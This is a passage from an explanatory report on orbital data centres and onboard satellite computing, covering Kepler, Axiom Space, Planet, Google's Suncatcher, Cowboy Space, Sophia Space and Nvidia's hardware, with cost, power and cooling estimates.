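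Kepler's relay prices give customers a reason to shrink their data before sending it to the ground. The company charges $1.50 per gigabyte if delivery can take more than an hour, $8 for delivery within 15 minutes and $10 for live streaming. The imaging satellite in the earlier example produces 1.5 terabytes of compressed images a day. Kepler's laser link could carry them in 80 minutes, but they would cost $12,000 a day at the 15-minute rate, before discounts. Sending 2 gigabytes of ship detections at the same rate would cost $16, although Kepler's smallest advertised commitment is $150,000.

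The saving from processing the images on Kepler's satellites is harder to calculate. Kepler quotes computing prices only on request, and its brochure does not show whether customers pay the relay price for raw data sent only as far as a Kepler computer.

The customer could also put an Orin on its own satellite. The smaller laser terminal draws 40 watts, and even the larger Orin modules can run on that much, so a satellite that can power the laser can probably power an Orin too. The satellite would then need to send only the detections over the relay.

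Kepler's computers make more sense for jobs that combine data from several satellites. They also suit instruments that customers place on Kepler's satellites, because their data is already on board. In its *Hosted Payload* brochure, Kepler (2026) offers such instruments an average of at least 400 watts of power, 8 terabytes of storage and a delay to the ground of less than 750 milliseconds.

### What Kepler sells, and to whom

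Kepler began selling computing in April 2025, before it had the satellites, by offering customers onboard computers to lease or buy (Kepler, 2025). The March 2026 announcement added a cloud-like service, in which several customers can use the network's computers at once while Kepler keeps their work separate.

The satellites were still in initial testing in March. Commercial service began only in August, as Kepler (2026) announced in *Kepler Delivers Optical Infrastructure for Real-Time Space Operations*. The satellites mainly relay data, with computing as an extra, although BetaKit's headline called them "space-based data centres".

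Kepler had 18 customers in April 2026, according to a TechCrunch count that Techraisal repeated. BetaKit's *Kepler's $430-million USD Series D launches Canadian space tech into a new orbit* (2026) names the Canadian and European space agencies, NorthStar, OroraTech and Vyoma as customers, but does not specify which of them use the Orin modules. Vyoma's latest contract is to put sensors that track orbital traffic on ten of the satellites due in 2028.

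Three companies have a clearer connection to the computing. Axiom Space bought two of Kepler's computers. NanoAvionics, a Lithuanian satellite maker, committed to buying capacity and plans to offer its customers the relay and the computing, according to Earth Imaging Journal (2026). Sophia Space began testing its software on Kepler's network in November 2026 but had released no performance results, as EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) reports.

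The published results are for the lasers. Kepler's test satellites first demonstrated laser links with each other in June 2024, and the company has since connected to more than ten ground stations. General Atomics, an American defense company, confirms that its laser terminal for aircraft connected to one of the test satellites.

Kepler does not seem to have published processing times, error counts or running hours for the Orin modules. Those figures would also be useful to others, because data from 40 modules in the same orbit would show how often Orin fails in practice, while beam tests can only estimate that rate.

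Kepler's next customers may be mostly military. The company raised $430 million (C$615 million) in November 2026. In *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit*, Mitry told Ladurantaye (2026) that much of the money would pay for detecting and tracking airborne threats that move at Mach 15 or faster. Ladurantaye includes fast jets among these threats, but no jet comes close to that speed. A missile at Mach 15 travels almost 3,000 km in ten minutes, so waiting for the next ground station would make a warning useless. The case for computing in orbit is stronger here than for most commercial uses, because a sensor and a computer on the same network could raise the alarm within seconds.

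Kepler plans to launch about 30 larger satellites in 2028, with links of up to 100 gigabits per second and more computing power. It has not said which computers they will carry. Several of the launches are on Falcon 9, and one is on Rocket Lab's Neutron.

### Axiom Space's data center units

Axiom Space, a Houston company building a commercial space station, uses the term "orbital data center" for several quite different computers. Its first prototype, AxDCU-1, went to the International Space Station on a SpaceX cargo flight in August 2025, though the company had planned to launch it in 2024.

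AxDCU-1 runs Red Hat Device Edge, software for computers that have to keep working with a poor connection. According to TechRadar, its programs come in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. This lets developers move software from a data center on the ground without rewriting it. ISS National Lab's *Orbital Data Center Launching to ISS to Advance Space Computing* (2025) describes the aims as faster processing of experiments on the station and software that can repair itself with little human help. The lab, which sponsored the project, did not name the processor.

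Axiom's next two units, Nodes 1 and 2, launched with Kepler's satellites in January 2026. Kepler's April 2025 release describes them as computing payloads that Axiom bought on Kepler's relay satellites. Aviation Week calls them "free-flying", which is true only in that they are not attached to a space station. Kepler provides their power, steering and laser links, and if a host satellite fails, Axiom loses the node on it. The design life in Kepler's payload brochure is five years.

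Axiom's web page on its orbital data centers describes a service much like Kepler's. A satellite sends raw data to a node, which filters images, detects features or compresses files, then sends on the result. If the connection to the ground drops, the node can store data and issue alerts on its own. Kepler's links carry 2.5 gigabits per second, but the page mistakenly lists them at 2.5 gigabytes per second, which is eight times too high.

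Axiom also advertises that its data centers operate "beyond national jurisdictions", which is misleading because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a spacecraft remains under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. For Kepler's satellites, that country is presumably Canada.

The third unit is due on the International Space Station in 2027. Axiom Space (2025) plans to give it more than a petabyte of storage and its own laser terminal, made by the American company Skyloom. It would depend less on Kepler than Nodes 1 and 2 do, because the station would power it and it could link to any satellite with a compatible terminal. It could still use Kepler's network to reach satellites and ground stations outside its range.

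| Axiom unit | Status in December 2026 | Dependence on Kepler | Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxDCU-1 | On the space station since August 2025 | None known | None confirmed |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | In orbit since January 2026 | Complete, as payloads on Kepler's satellites | Probably Jetson Orin, not confirmed |
| Space station node | Planned for 2027 | Optional, as a relay | None named |

Nvidia did not say in March which of its products Axiom was using. In August, its *Space Computing* page still listed Axiom as an orbital data center partner, again without naming the hardware. The December version does not mention Axiom.

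Nodes 1 and 2 most likely use Jetson Orin, because Axiom bought Kepler's standard computing payload and Kepler's computing service runs on Orin. Deutscher also lists room for customers' own hardware as an upgrade for 2028, which suggests that the current satellites carry only Kepler's design. If each node is one satellite's set of four modules, Axiom may own eight of the 40 modules, though Kepler has not said whether its total includes Axiom's.

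The 2027 unit's main chip is a different kind of processor, Microchip's PIC64-HPSC, which the company designed for reliable computing in space with some funding from NASA. The announcement does not name a GPU.

Axiom has said little about how its nodes are being used. In 2025, its interim chief executive, Kam Ghaffarian, promised cloud services, "not just demonstrations of capabilities", and said Axiom already had agreements with users around the world (Payload, *Axiom Launching Two Data Centers to LEO This Year*). Axiom still doesn't name those users or report any results from the nodes on its web page. The company aims to grow from kilowatts to megawatts of computing after 2030.

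### Forty Orin modules against one Rubin GPU

Kepler's 40 modules together are slower than one Rubin GPU. Kepler has not said which version of Orin it uses, so the table shows the total for three versions. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, in petaops (million billion operations per second). Orin's ratings are for whole numbers and Rubin's are for floating-point numbers, which can represent a wider range, so the comparison is approximate.

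| Hardware | Speed (petaops) | Share of one Rubin GPU | Total memory | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Orin NX 16GB | 3.1 | 18% | 640 GB | 1.6 kW |
| 40 AGX Orin Industrial | 5.0 | 28% | 2,560 GB | 3.0 kW |
| 40 AGX Orin 64GB | 5.5 | 31% | 2,560 GB | 2.4 kW |
| One Rubin GPU | 17.5 | 100% | 288 GB | 1.8 or 2.3 kW |

Orin also comes in smaller versions, so Kepler's total could be even lower. The gap would look wider using Nvidia's advertised ratings, which are 6.3 to 11 petaops for the 40 modules (8-bit numbers with sparsity) and 50 petaops for Rubin (4-bit numbers with sparsity).

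Kepler compares more favorably with Starcloud. Its modules are rated at about the speed of 1.6 to 2.8 H100s, while Starcloud-1 has one H100 that it can probably power for less than three hours a day. If Kepler can run its modules most of the time, it has far more usable computing in orbit.

The 40 modules together have more memory than a Rubin GPU, but it is split among them. A module with 64 GB can hold a language model of about 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and one with 16 GB can hold about 25 billion. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, would not fit on any one of Kepler's satellites even if all four modules could share their memory.

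Splitting the work across separate processors hardly matters for image analysis. In the earlier example, one Orin NX needed about three and a half hours to search a satellite's daily images for ships. Forty of them running around the clock could do the same for about 270 satellites, if the laser links could deliver the images fast enough.

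## Planet: analyzing satellite images in orbit and on the ground

Planet Labs (Planet) takes its own satellite pictures, unlike Kepler, whose computers need pictures from other companies' satellites. Three NASA scientists founded the San Francisco company in 2010. It sells the pictures and, increasingly, analysis of what they show.

Planet's main fleet, made up of small satellites called Doves, has photographed nearly all the world's land almost every day since 2017 at 3 meters per pixel, according to the company's documentation. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, counted 97 Planet satellites of all types in orbit that September. At 3 meters per pixel, one full set of pictures of the world's land has about 17 trillion pixels. With four color bands of 12 bits each, that would be roughly 100 terabytes before compression.

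Many customers don't need these pictures quickly. A forester checking for illegal logging can wait a day. But Planet also sells to disaster agencies and to the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which recently extended a contract for maritime surveillance. Three hours after a satellite photographs a ship traveling at 15 knots, the ship could be anywhere within an area of about 22,000 square kilometers, compared with only 6 square kilometers after three minutes.

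Faster processing shortens only part of the delay. If a satellite passes over a place once a day, an event there happens on average 12 hours before the next picture.

### Finding airplanes from orbit

In June 2024, Planet announced that it would put an Nvidia Jetson computer on Pelican-2, one of its high-resolution satellites (Planet, 2024). Its first successful object detection aboard a satellite came on March 25, 2026, when Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, from an altitude of 500 km, and an AI model running on the satellite's Jetson Orin found airplanes in the picture.

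Planet (2026) reports a detection accuracy of 80% in its announcement, *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space*, but does not define accuracy. The figure could mean that the model found 80% of the airplanes or that 80% of the objects it marked were airplanes. Planet also does not say how many airplanes there were. If there were ten, one mistake would change the result by 10 percentage points. Large aircraft parked in a desert are also probably among the easier objects to detect.

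The model's one disadvantage was that it worked on raw images. On the ground, Planet normally corrects images before analyzing them.

Planet has not published the time from image to alert. It says the model found the airplanes "in moments", which is believable. At the speed assumed in the earlier ship-detection example, an Orin NX would need about a second to search 10 square kilometers of airport at 50 cm per pixel. The customer's wait therefore depends mostly on how soon the satellite can reach a ground station or a relay. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said the work could cut the time to an answer "from hours to minutes", but this is a goal that Planet did not measure in the test.

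After the model detects an airplane in an image, software has to convert the airplane's pixel position into a latitude and longitude. From 500 km up, an error of a hundredth of a degree in the camera's direction shifts the result by almost 90 meters. In Planet's design, the satellite does this conversion in orbit and sends down a short list of locations over links between satellites, but the company reported only the detection step.

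Planet called the test "one of the first" of its kind, which is fair, since smaller satellites had already run AI on other companies' chips. UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management* describes two missions, HAMMER and Φ-Sat-2, that use an Intel vision processor for tasks such as finding ships and mapping floods.

A later test on YAM-9, a satellite from the American startup Loft Orbital, used a more flexible kind of model. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) reports that the satellite runs Google's Gemma 3, which can look for whatever an operator describes in ordinary words. Operators can change the target by uploading a new sentence, which is much quicker than uploading a new model. In a test on the ground, the system sorted 7,960 images into categories such as beach or farmland with 88.2%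 accuracy. By July 2026, it had analyzed only two live pictures in orbit. Its accuracy is not comparable with Planet's 80%, because naming the type of scene is a different task from finding each airplane in it.

Planet plans to use Nvidia's newer Thor computer on its next satellites.

| Satellite | What it photographs | Nvidia computer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Nearly all land, almost daily, at 3 m per pixel | None known | In orbit |
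| Current Pelican | Chosen places in high resolution | Jetson Orin, confirmed on Pelican-4 | In orbit |
| Next Pelican | Chosen places at about 30 cm per pixel | Thor | First one from the Berlin factory due by the end of 2026 |
| Owl | Broad areas | Thor | In development |

The next Pelicans weigh about 300 kilograms each. Planet (2026) says its new factory in Berlin could eventually build 60 satellites a year. The company wants to introduce Owl sooner than planned, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*.

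In its March release, Planet said it had successfully tested Thor for use in space. Huang may have been referring to that test when he called Thor "radiation approved" the same day. But Planet published no results and did not say whether the test involved ionizing radiation.

### Processing pictures on the ground

Planet's ground processing affects far more of its pictures than the onboard computers do, though most coverage of Nvidia's March announcement skipped it. Planet is moving three of the main processing steps from CPUs to GPUs, which suit this kind of repetitive work. Orthorectification corrects for the camera's angle and for hills, so that every pixel lands in the right place on a map. Atmospheric compensation removes the effects of haze and scattered light, which makes pictures from different days comparable. Compositing combines several pictures into one.

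Planet is writing this software in CUDA so that it can run in the cloud, at ground stations or on a Thor in orbit. In March, the company was still working to demonstrate the faster processing. It said it would use Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the ground but did not name the RTX PRO 6000, the Blackwell GPU that Nvidia promoted for this job.

Planet and Nvidia are also working on a way to search the archive by content. A neural network turns each piece of a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar scenes. To find more places that look like a particular mine, a computer looks for embeddings close to that mine's. If each square kilometer had an embedding of 1,000 numbers at 2 bytes each, the embedding would take up 2 kilobytes, compared with about 670 kilobytes for the picture. The search is faster because it reads less data, but an embedding that small could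 easily leave out a single truck.

### One hundred times faster than what?

Nvidia claims that the RTX PRO 6000 analyzes large image archives up to 100 times faster than "legacy CPU-based batch systems". Nvidia does not name the CPU, task, software or images used in the comparison. Further down its *Space Computing* page, it drops "up to" and "legacy" and claims "100x faster than CPU-based systems".

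The GPU's memory speed does not explain a 100-fold gain. The RTX reads its memory at about 1.6 terabytes a second, only a third faster than Nvidia's own Vera CPU and about 12 times faster than a server CPU from 2017, which might manage 0.13 terabytes a second. Memory speed matters for simple corrections because the chip spends more time fetching pixels than calculating. An AI model does much more arithmetic per pixel, so a 100-fold gain over an old CPU is plausible there.

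Batch processing could account for much of the rest. A batch system collects pictures and processes them together, so a picture may wait a long time before processing starts. If a picture waits 55 minutes and then takes 5 minutes to process on the old CPU, a GPU that is ten times faster and starts immediately would finish in 30 seconds, which is 120 times faster overall. The old CPU would take 5 minutes if it started immediately, so changing the schedule alone would give a twelvefold gain.

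Storage speed can also limit how quickly a GPU analyzes old images. Reading one petabyte of them at 10 gigabytes a second takes almost 28 hours, however fast the GPU is.

A fair test would run the same task on the same images, using a current server CPU with all its cores busy and software written to use them well. Both systems would start at the same point, and the times would include reading the files. For a company with an archive as large as Planet's, the cost and energy per image would be more useful than the speed of one chip.

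Nvidia's researchers were more specific about CorrDiff, the AI model that Marshall mentioned in Nvidia's release. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that CorrDiff runs on one GPU at least 22 times faster than a conventional weather simulation on 928 CPU cores, and uses 1,300 times less energy. This still compares two different methods, since CorrDiff learns to imitate the simulation's results, but the paper specifies the baseline.

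### How CorrDiff adds detail

CorrDiff turns coarse weather data into finer data. In the original version, the input is a map of the area around Taiwan with 36 by 36 points, 25 km apart. The output has 448 by 448 points, 2 km apart, or about 155 for each point in the input. CorrDiff produces it in two steps:

fine map = average of the likely maps + a random correction

A neural network first predicts the average, which gets the large features right but looks blurry because averaging many possible rain bands in slightly different places smears them out. A diffusion model then generates the correction. During training, the researchers add noise to real examples until only noise is left, and the model learns to remove it step by step. The trained model can then start from fresh noise and produce a new correction that fits the coarse map, with a different, sharp result each time.

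Mardani and colleagues first tried to generate the whole map with a diffusion model, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent patterns. Splitting the task helps because the first network removes the predictable part of the variation, so the correction varies less than the full map and is easier to learn.

The researchers trained CorrDiff on three years of data and tested it on 205 points in time from the following year. Interpolating the coarse map gave an average temperature error of 0.97 degrees. The first step alone cut this to 0.64, and averaging 32 complete CorrDiff runs gave 0.65, so the diffusion step did not make the best single estimate more accurate. It did make each map more realistic and provide a range of possible outcomes. A score for the whole range improved from 0.64 to 0.55, where lower is better.

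However, the 32 runs varied too little, and the true value often fell outside their range. A user who trusted the agreement between runs would be overconfident.

### From weather maps to photographs

Planet wants to use CorrDiff to sharpen images from its Dove satellites, but Nvidia designed the model for weather data. CorrDiff can work on other kinds of data after retraining. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) describes training it from scratch on ocean data without changing its design. But Mardani and colleagues say that sharpening ordinary photographs is much simpler than their weather task, and that plain diffusion models already do it well. CorrDiff's two-step design may therefore bring Planet little benefit.

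CorrDiff, which Planet calls "physics-informed", has a two-step structure based on an idea from fluid dynamics. That structure contains no information about what a roof or a road should look like, so the model has to learn this from sharper images.

The model may invent details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), which tests the problem on satellite images, explains that many different sharp pictures can fit the same coarse one. A car covers about 9 square meters, the same as one Dove pixel. The car can make that pixel brighter or darker, but the pixel cannot show which way the car is facing.

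Planet already sells sharpened images through a product called SuperRes, which uses ESRGAN, an older type of AI model, to turn 3-meter pixels into 2-meter ones. Planet trained it on about 120,000 pairs of images, each matching a Dove image with a much sharper one taken within 12 hours. *Planet SuperRes*, by Davis, Perin and colleagues, shows that the model made blurred lettering on the roof of a San Francisco arena legible. But in a crowded parking lot, it drew individual cars that could have the wrong shape or direction.

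SuperRes includes a confidence score for each pixel, which was correctly low in the parking lot. But the score estimates the error in brightness, and it also falls when the training pictures were slightly misaligned, so customers cannot use it to determine whether a particular car exists. Planet's *SuperRes Overview* warns that the model may invent objects or miss real ones, and makes customers responsible for checking.

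CorrDiff could help by producing several versions of the same picture. A car that appears in only half of them is clearly a guess. But if the versions are too similar, as they were when CorrDiff was used for weather, an invented car could appear in all of them.

*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) notes that two common image-quality scores, both of which Planet reports for SuperRes, match human judgment imperfectly, and proposes testing sharpened satellite images on the tasks people use them for. Planet could, for example, count cars in sharpened Dove images and compare the totals with counts from a higher-resolution image taken at the same time. Planet does not seem to have published such a test for CorrDiff or released a product that uses the model.

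### A Planet satellite with Google's chips

Planet works with Nvidia on computing aboard satellites and processing on the ground. It works on orbital data centers with Google, whose Project Suncatcher uses Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Nvidia's *Space Computing* page lists Planet as a user of onboard AI but not as an orbital data center partner.

Google and Planet built a prototype satellite together, Google announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). It launched from California on October 1, 2026, on a shared Falcon 9 flight, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). On October 30, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit, a haiku by Google's Gemma 4 model.

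The satellite carries four TPUs but generates at most 1 kilowatt. It can run only one of them at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Like Starcloud-1, it tests whether the chips work in orbit and is far too small to be a useful data center.

Google now plans to test how the TPUs handle heat and ionizing radiation. If the satellite ran one TPU for 20 minutes of every 95-minute orbit, it would have only about two silent errors a year, at the rate Google's beam tests imply. One prototype can therefore show whether the error rate is far higher than expected, but it would need years to measure the rate accurately.

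As of December 2026, the prototype remains the project's only satellite in orbit. If its chips hold up, Google plans to launch two more in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them.

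## Aetherflux and Sophia Space: two designs for purpose-built satellites

Aetherflux and Sophia Space both began with plans to collect solar power in space and send it to Earth, then decided to use the power in orbit instead. Aetherflux, which renamed itself Cowboy Space in May 2026, wants to turn the upper stage of a rocket into a one-megawatt data center with hundreds of Rubin GPUs. Sophia Space is developing a flat panel one meter square that runs four Jetson Orins and has no pumps.

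### From beaming power to using it in orbit

Baiju Bhatt, a co-founder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, started Aetherflux in 2024. Its satellites would use solar electricity to power an infrared laser aimed at a receiver on the ground, which would turn the light back into electricity. Reim reports in *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo* that the company raised $50 million in April 2025 and planned to transmit about 1 kilowatt in its first test. It wanted to supply the US Defense Department and disaster relief operations, which sometimes pay a lot for electricity because the alternative is bringing in diesel.

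Beaming wastes too much power for most other customers. The same problem led Starcloud's founders to switch from solar power stations to data centers. A cloud can also block a laser beam entirely.

On December 9, 2025, Aetherflux announced a data center project called Galactic Brain, with a first satellite due in early 2027. The company's main argument was speed. Connecting a new data center to the grid takes five to seven years or more in major US markets, it said in a post quoted in *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*. The $275 million round, in May 2026, valued the company at $2 billion.

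Cowboy Space is still working on beaming power. Its first satellite, Reason-1, carries a kilowatt-class laser. It launched on October 1, 2026, apparently on the same Falcon 9 rideshare flight as Google's prototype. Cowboy Space describes the technology as central to its data centers, but a satellite that uses its own power doesn't need to beam it anywhere. The company may still learn something from the mission about solar panels and aiming lasers.

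### A rocket stage as a data center

The company is also developing its own rocket, the 86-meter Big Iron. Its upper stage would stay in orbit, unfold into a satellite 132 meters by 73 meters and run five racks of Vera Rubin GPUs (Woodburn, 2026, *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket*). The rocket's steel skin would become the radiator, and ammonia would serve as both propellant and coolant. Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer, argues that a company launching a separate satellite pays to lift the same metal twice.

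The skin looks far too small to be the only radiator. In Turyshev's model, one megawatt of computing needs 2,500 square meters of radiating surface at 77°C, and about 3,300 at the 60°C that would suit Rubin better. Big Iron has to travel by road, so it is unlikely to be much more than 5 meters wide. At that width, the outside of the whole rocket would measure about 1,350 square meters, including the first stage, which does not go to orbit. The satellite will probably need extra radiator panels, which would add back some of the weight the design is supposed to save.

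Weight is already tight. Big Iron should lift at least 15 tonnes, probably not counting the upper stage. Five racks built for use on the ground weigh almost 7 tonnes, which would leave about 8 tonnes for the solar panels and everything else. Turyshev's panels for a satellite of this power weigh 16.9 tonnes. Cowboy Space could strip down the racks, but it would still need much lighter panels than his.

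The company applied to the FCC on May 14, 2026, for up to 20,000 of these satellites, at altitudes of 700 to 1,000 km. SatNews (2026) calls this the largest orbital data center plan on paper, but Starcloud had already applied for 88,000 smaller satellites with the same total power, 20 gigawatts. Each Cowboy Space satellite is also an upper stage, so it needs its own launch. If the satellites lasted five years, as Starcloud expects of its own, maintaining the full constellation would take 11 launches a day.

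Big Iron's first flight is due in late 2028, according to *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026). In October 2026, Cowboy Space tested a combustion chamber for the rocket's engine at a NASA center. It has also leased a 27,000-square-meter plant in Kent, Washington, to build the spacecraft, according to *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* (Boyle, 2026).

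### Has Cowboy Space ordered Space-1?

There is no public evidence that Aetherflux has ordered Space-1 modules. Bhatt praised Space-1 by name in Nvidia's March release, and in May Aetherflux said it was "collaborating with NVIDIA to deploy" the modules. It did not mention an order, quantity, price or delivery date.

SatNews reports that the computers in Cowboy Space's FCC application would be built around Space-1, but that the company told the FCC its satellite design was unfinished and would require a license modification before service begins. Nvidia's *Space Computing* page lists Cowboy Space as an orbital data center partner in a passage about Space-1. The listing is weak evidence that the company will use the module, because the same list includes Kepler and Sophia Space, which use Jetson Orin.

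The number of GPUs seems to have changed too. The application's figure is just under 800 per satellite, which leaves 1.25 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. The equivalent in a ground rack is about 2.7 to 3.2 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. The October plan was for five standard racks, which would have only 360 GPUs and use about 955 kilowatts at the lower setting, within the satellite's power supply. The application's figure may count the two pieces of silicon in each Rubin GPU separately, in which case the actual number was always about 400.

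Racks would also suit a satellite this large better than Space-1 modules would, since the modules are meant for smaller spacecraft. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the module in May as one CPU with two Rubin GPUs, so a satellite with 360 GPUs would need 180 modules.

A smaller satellite is a more likely first user. In May, Cowboy Space planned to fly Space-1 modules on its first Galactic Brain satellite in early 2027, according to ISS Tracker's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. By October, it was calling its next satellite Reason-2 and planning to launch it sometime in 2027. The satellite's GPUs would process weather data for the US government, among other work, but Woodburn does not specify which GPUs. Cowboy Space clearly intends to use Vera Rubin hardware, but its commitment to Space-1 itself looks weak.

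### Sophia Space's tiles

Sophia Space, based in Pasadena, California, began with a Caltech project on solar power from space. Leon Alkalai, who had spent 32 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, founded the company in 2023 to develop a different use for the project's large, thin panels. He and six other inventors designed a panel that uses the power it collects for computing. Sophia Space and Caltech received a joint US patent on the design in July 2026, according to Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*.

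Each panel, which the company calls a TILE, is one meter square and one centimeter thick. GeekWire gives the size as 4 inches square, but a tile that small would collect about 4 watts, too little to power one Orin. AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026) confirms the larger size.

Solar cells cover the side that faces the Sun. Behind them, four Jetson Orins press against a heat spreader, which passes their heat to an aluminum radiator on the dark side. The company plans to sell single tiles to attach to other satellites, groups of about 40 tiles, and eventually arrays of about 2,500 that would supply one megawatt. That works out to 400 watts per tile, which requires the cells to convert 29% of the sunlight that hits them. The best space cells can do this, but ordinary silicon cells cannot.

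Sophia Space's chief executive, Rob DeMillo, told Payload that 92% of a tile's power goes to computing, compared with 66 to 72% in systems with active cooling (*Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech*). In Turyshev's model, a satellite with a separate radiator uses 80% of its power for computing, so the tile's advantage may be smaller than DeMillo suggests.

### How much heat one tile can shed

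A tile can do without pumps because it never has much heat to move. All the electricity its computers use comes from sunlight on the same square meter, and the back is just as large as the front. Adding the heat from the solar cells and from Earth that Gaalema and colleagues calculated for their similar panel, the total is:

400 watts of electricity + 80 from the solar cells + 12 from Earth = 492 watts

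By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a one-square-meter surface with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off that much at about 40°C. This assumes good insulation between the solar cells and the computers. Without it, both sides would settle at about 62°C, still below the 80°C at which researchers have tested Orin in particle beams.

The table shows how hot the back would get with different computers running at full power. The only heat included is each computer's own power and the same 92 watts from other sources.

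| Computer on one tile | Full power (watts) | Share of the tile's 400 watts | Temperature of the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Orin NX | 160 | 40% | –8°C |
| Four AGX Orin 64GB | 240 | 60% | 11°C |
| Four AGX Orin Industrial | 300 | 75% | 23°C |
| One H100 | 700 | 175% | 80°C |
| One Rubin GPU, lower setting | 1,800 | 450% | 166°C |

Four Orins of any type fit easily, and two IGX Thor modules would also fit, at 260 watts. The temperature in the coldest row suggests why the tile's batteries and memory would need the small heating system that Aerospace America describes.

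One tile could not power or cool a Rubin GPU. The GPU needs more than four times the power that a tile can generate, and the back of the tile would have to run at 166°C to shed the heat, while Nvidia's chips slow down above 105°C. Several tiles could not jointly power and cool the GPU, because they exchange only data, through optical fibers. It would need a single tile of about 5 square meters.

Even then, the heat would have to spread out from a single chip. In a plain aluminum sheet 2 millimeters thick, an Orin giving off 40 watts through a patch 10 centimeters wide would be about 25 degrees hotter than the edges of its quarter of the tile. One chip in the middle of the tile giving off 368 watts would be more than 300 degrees hotter than the edges. Sophia Space's design therefore works best with several small chips. A larger chip would need a much better heat spreader, such as the vapor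 chamber that Gaalema and colleagues propose.

A thicker sheet would also help, but it would weigh more. DeMillo says the 2,500-tile array should fit inside a Falcon 9, which can lift at most 22.8 tonnes to low Earth orbit. That limits each tile to about 9 kilograms, and a 2-millimeter aluminum sheet alone weighs 5.4 kilograms. The company expects to build such arrays in the 2030s, by which time SpaceX plans to have retired the Falcon 9, so it will probably need another rocket anyway.

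### One megawatt from each design

| | One Cowboy Space satellite | 2,500 Sophia Space tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia hardware | Five racks, 360 Rubin GPUs | 10,000 Jetson Orins |
| Power per square meter | About 100 watts across its full width and length | 400 watts |
| Cooling | Ammonia loop and rocket skin | Heat spreaders and aluminum backs |
| Computing lost if one unit fails | 20% per rack | 0.04% per tile |

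Sophia Space gets more power from each square meter, perhaps partly because Cowboy Space's satellite has gaps between its panels. But Cowboy Space would do far more computing with the same megawatt. For 8-bit calculations without sparsity, 360 Rubin GPUs are rated at 5 to 8 times the speed of 10,000 Orins, depending on the Orin model. The Rubin GPUs could also run models with trillions of parameters, which would run very slowly if split among thousands of Orins.

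Sophia Space's tiles should tolerate failures better than Cowboy Space's satellite. Each tile has its own power and cooling, and the operating system moves work away from a failed tile or a failed group of processors within a tile. A small hole in a tile's solid aluminum radiator does little harm. In Cowboy Space's satellite, a hole in the skin could drain the ammonia and stop all five racks, unless valves divide the loop into sections. The satellite could also lose some of its propellant.

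Still, the tiles in a large array would depend on shared parts, such as the system that keeps the array facing the Sun. If that system fails, every tile loses power. Sophia Space plans to replace tiles about every six years because ionizing radiation and debris damage them, but nobody has shown how to do this cheaply in orbit.

### What has flown so far

Neither company has flown its own AI computer. Reason-1 is in orbit, but its purpose is to beam power, and in late October Cowboy Space was still preparing for its first attempt to do so. Yaffe said tests up to that point had raised "zero red flags".

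Sophia Space has only software in orbit, which has been on Kepler's satellites since November 2026. It planned to build two tiles and begin testing them on the ground in 2026, but it does not seem to have published any temperature measurements. Those would be the most useful evidence for its design, and the company could get them without a launch by testing the tiles in a vacuum chamber with a lamp in place of the Sun.

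Sophia Space's first tile is due to fly in 2027 on a satellite made by the American company Apex, according to Reim's *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat*. In January 2026, Sophia Space expected to have products available in 2027, but by the summer it planned to start sales in 2028.

Sophia Space has raised $13.5 million, including a $10 million seed round, which is much less than Cowboy Space has raised. In September 2026, Sophia Space (2026) announced a $300 million framework with SLI, an aerospace leasing company, for ten satellites. Boyle (2026), in *Sophia Space and SLI set the terms for a $300M deal*, describes it as a long-term operating lease, in which the financing company normally owns the equipment and the user pays rent. The two companies have agreed on terms, but that doesn't mean the money is in place. At an average of $30 million per satellite, SLI would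 be taking a large risk on a tile that has never flown, so the 2027 test will probably be very important to the deal.

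## Kyber Galaxy: the 72-GPU system announced with SpaceX

On December 1, 2026, at a GTC conference in Washington, D.C., Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack for orbital data centers. Like the ground rack, it links 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs to work as one computer. By the 8-bit ratings used above, one unit would be 230 to 400 times as fast as Kepler's 40 Orin modules combined.

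Nvidia is designing the system with SpaceX, which wants it for Starmind, a planned constellation of up to a million data center satellites. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) says other AI spacecraft could also use the system. Nvidia said in its release that the work would produce a reference architecture, a blueprint that other space companies can build from.

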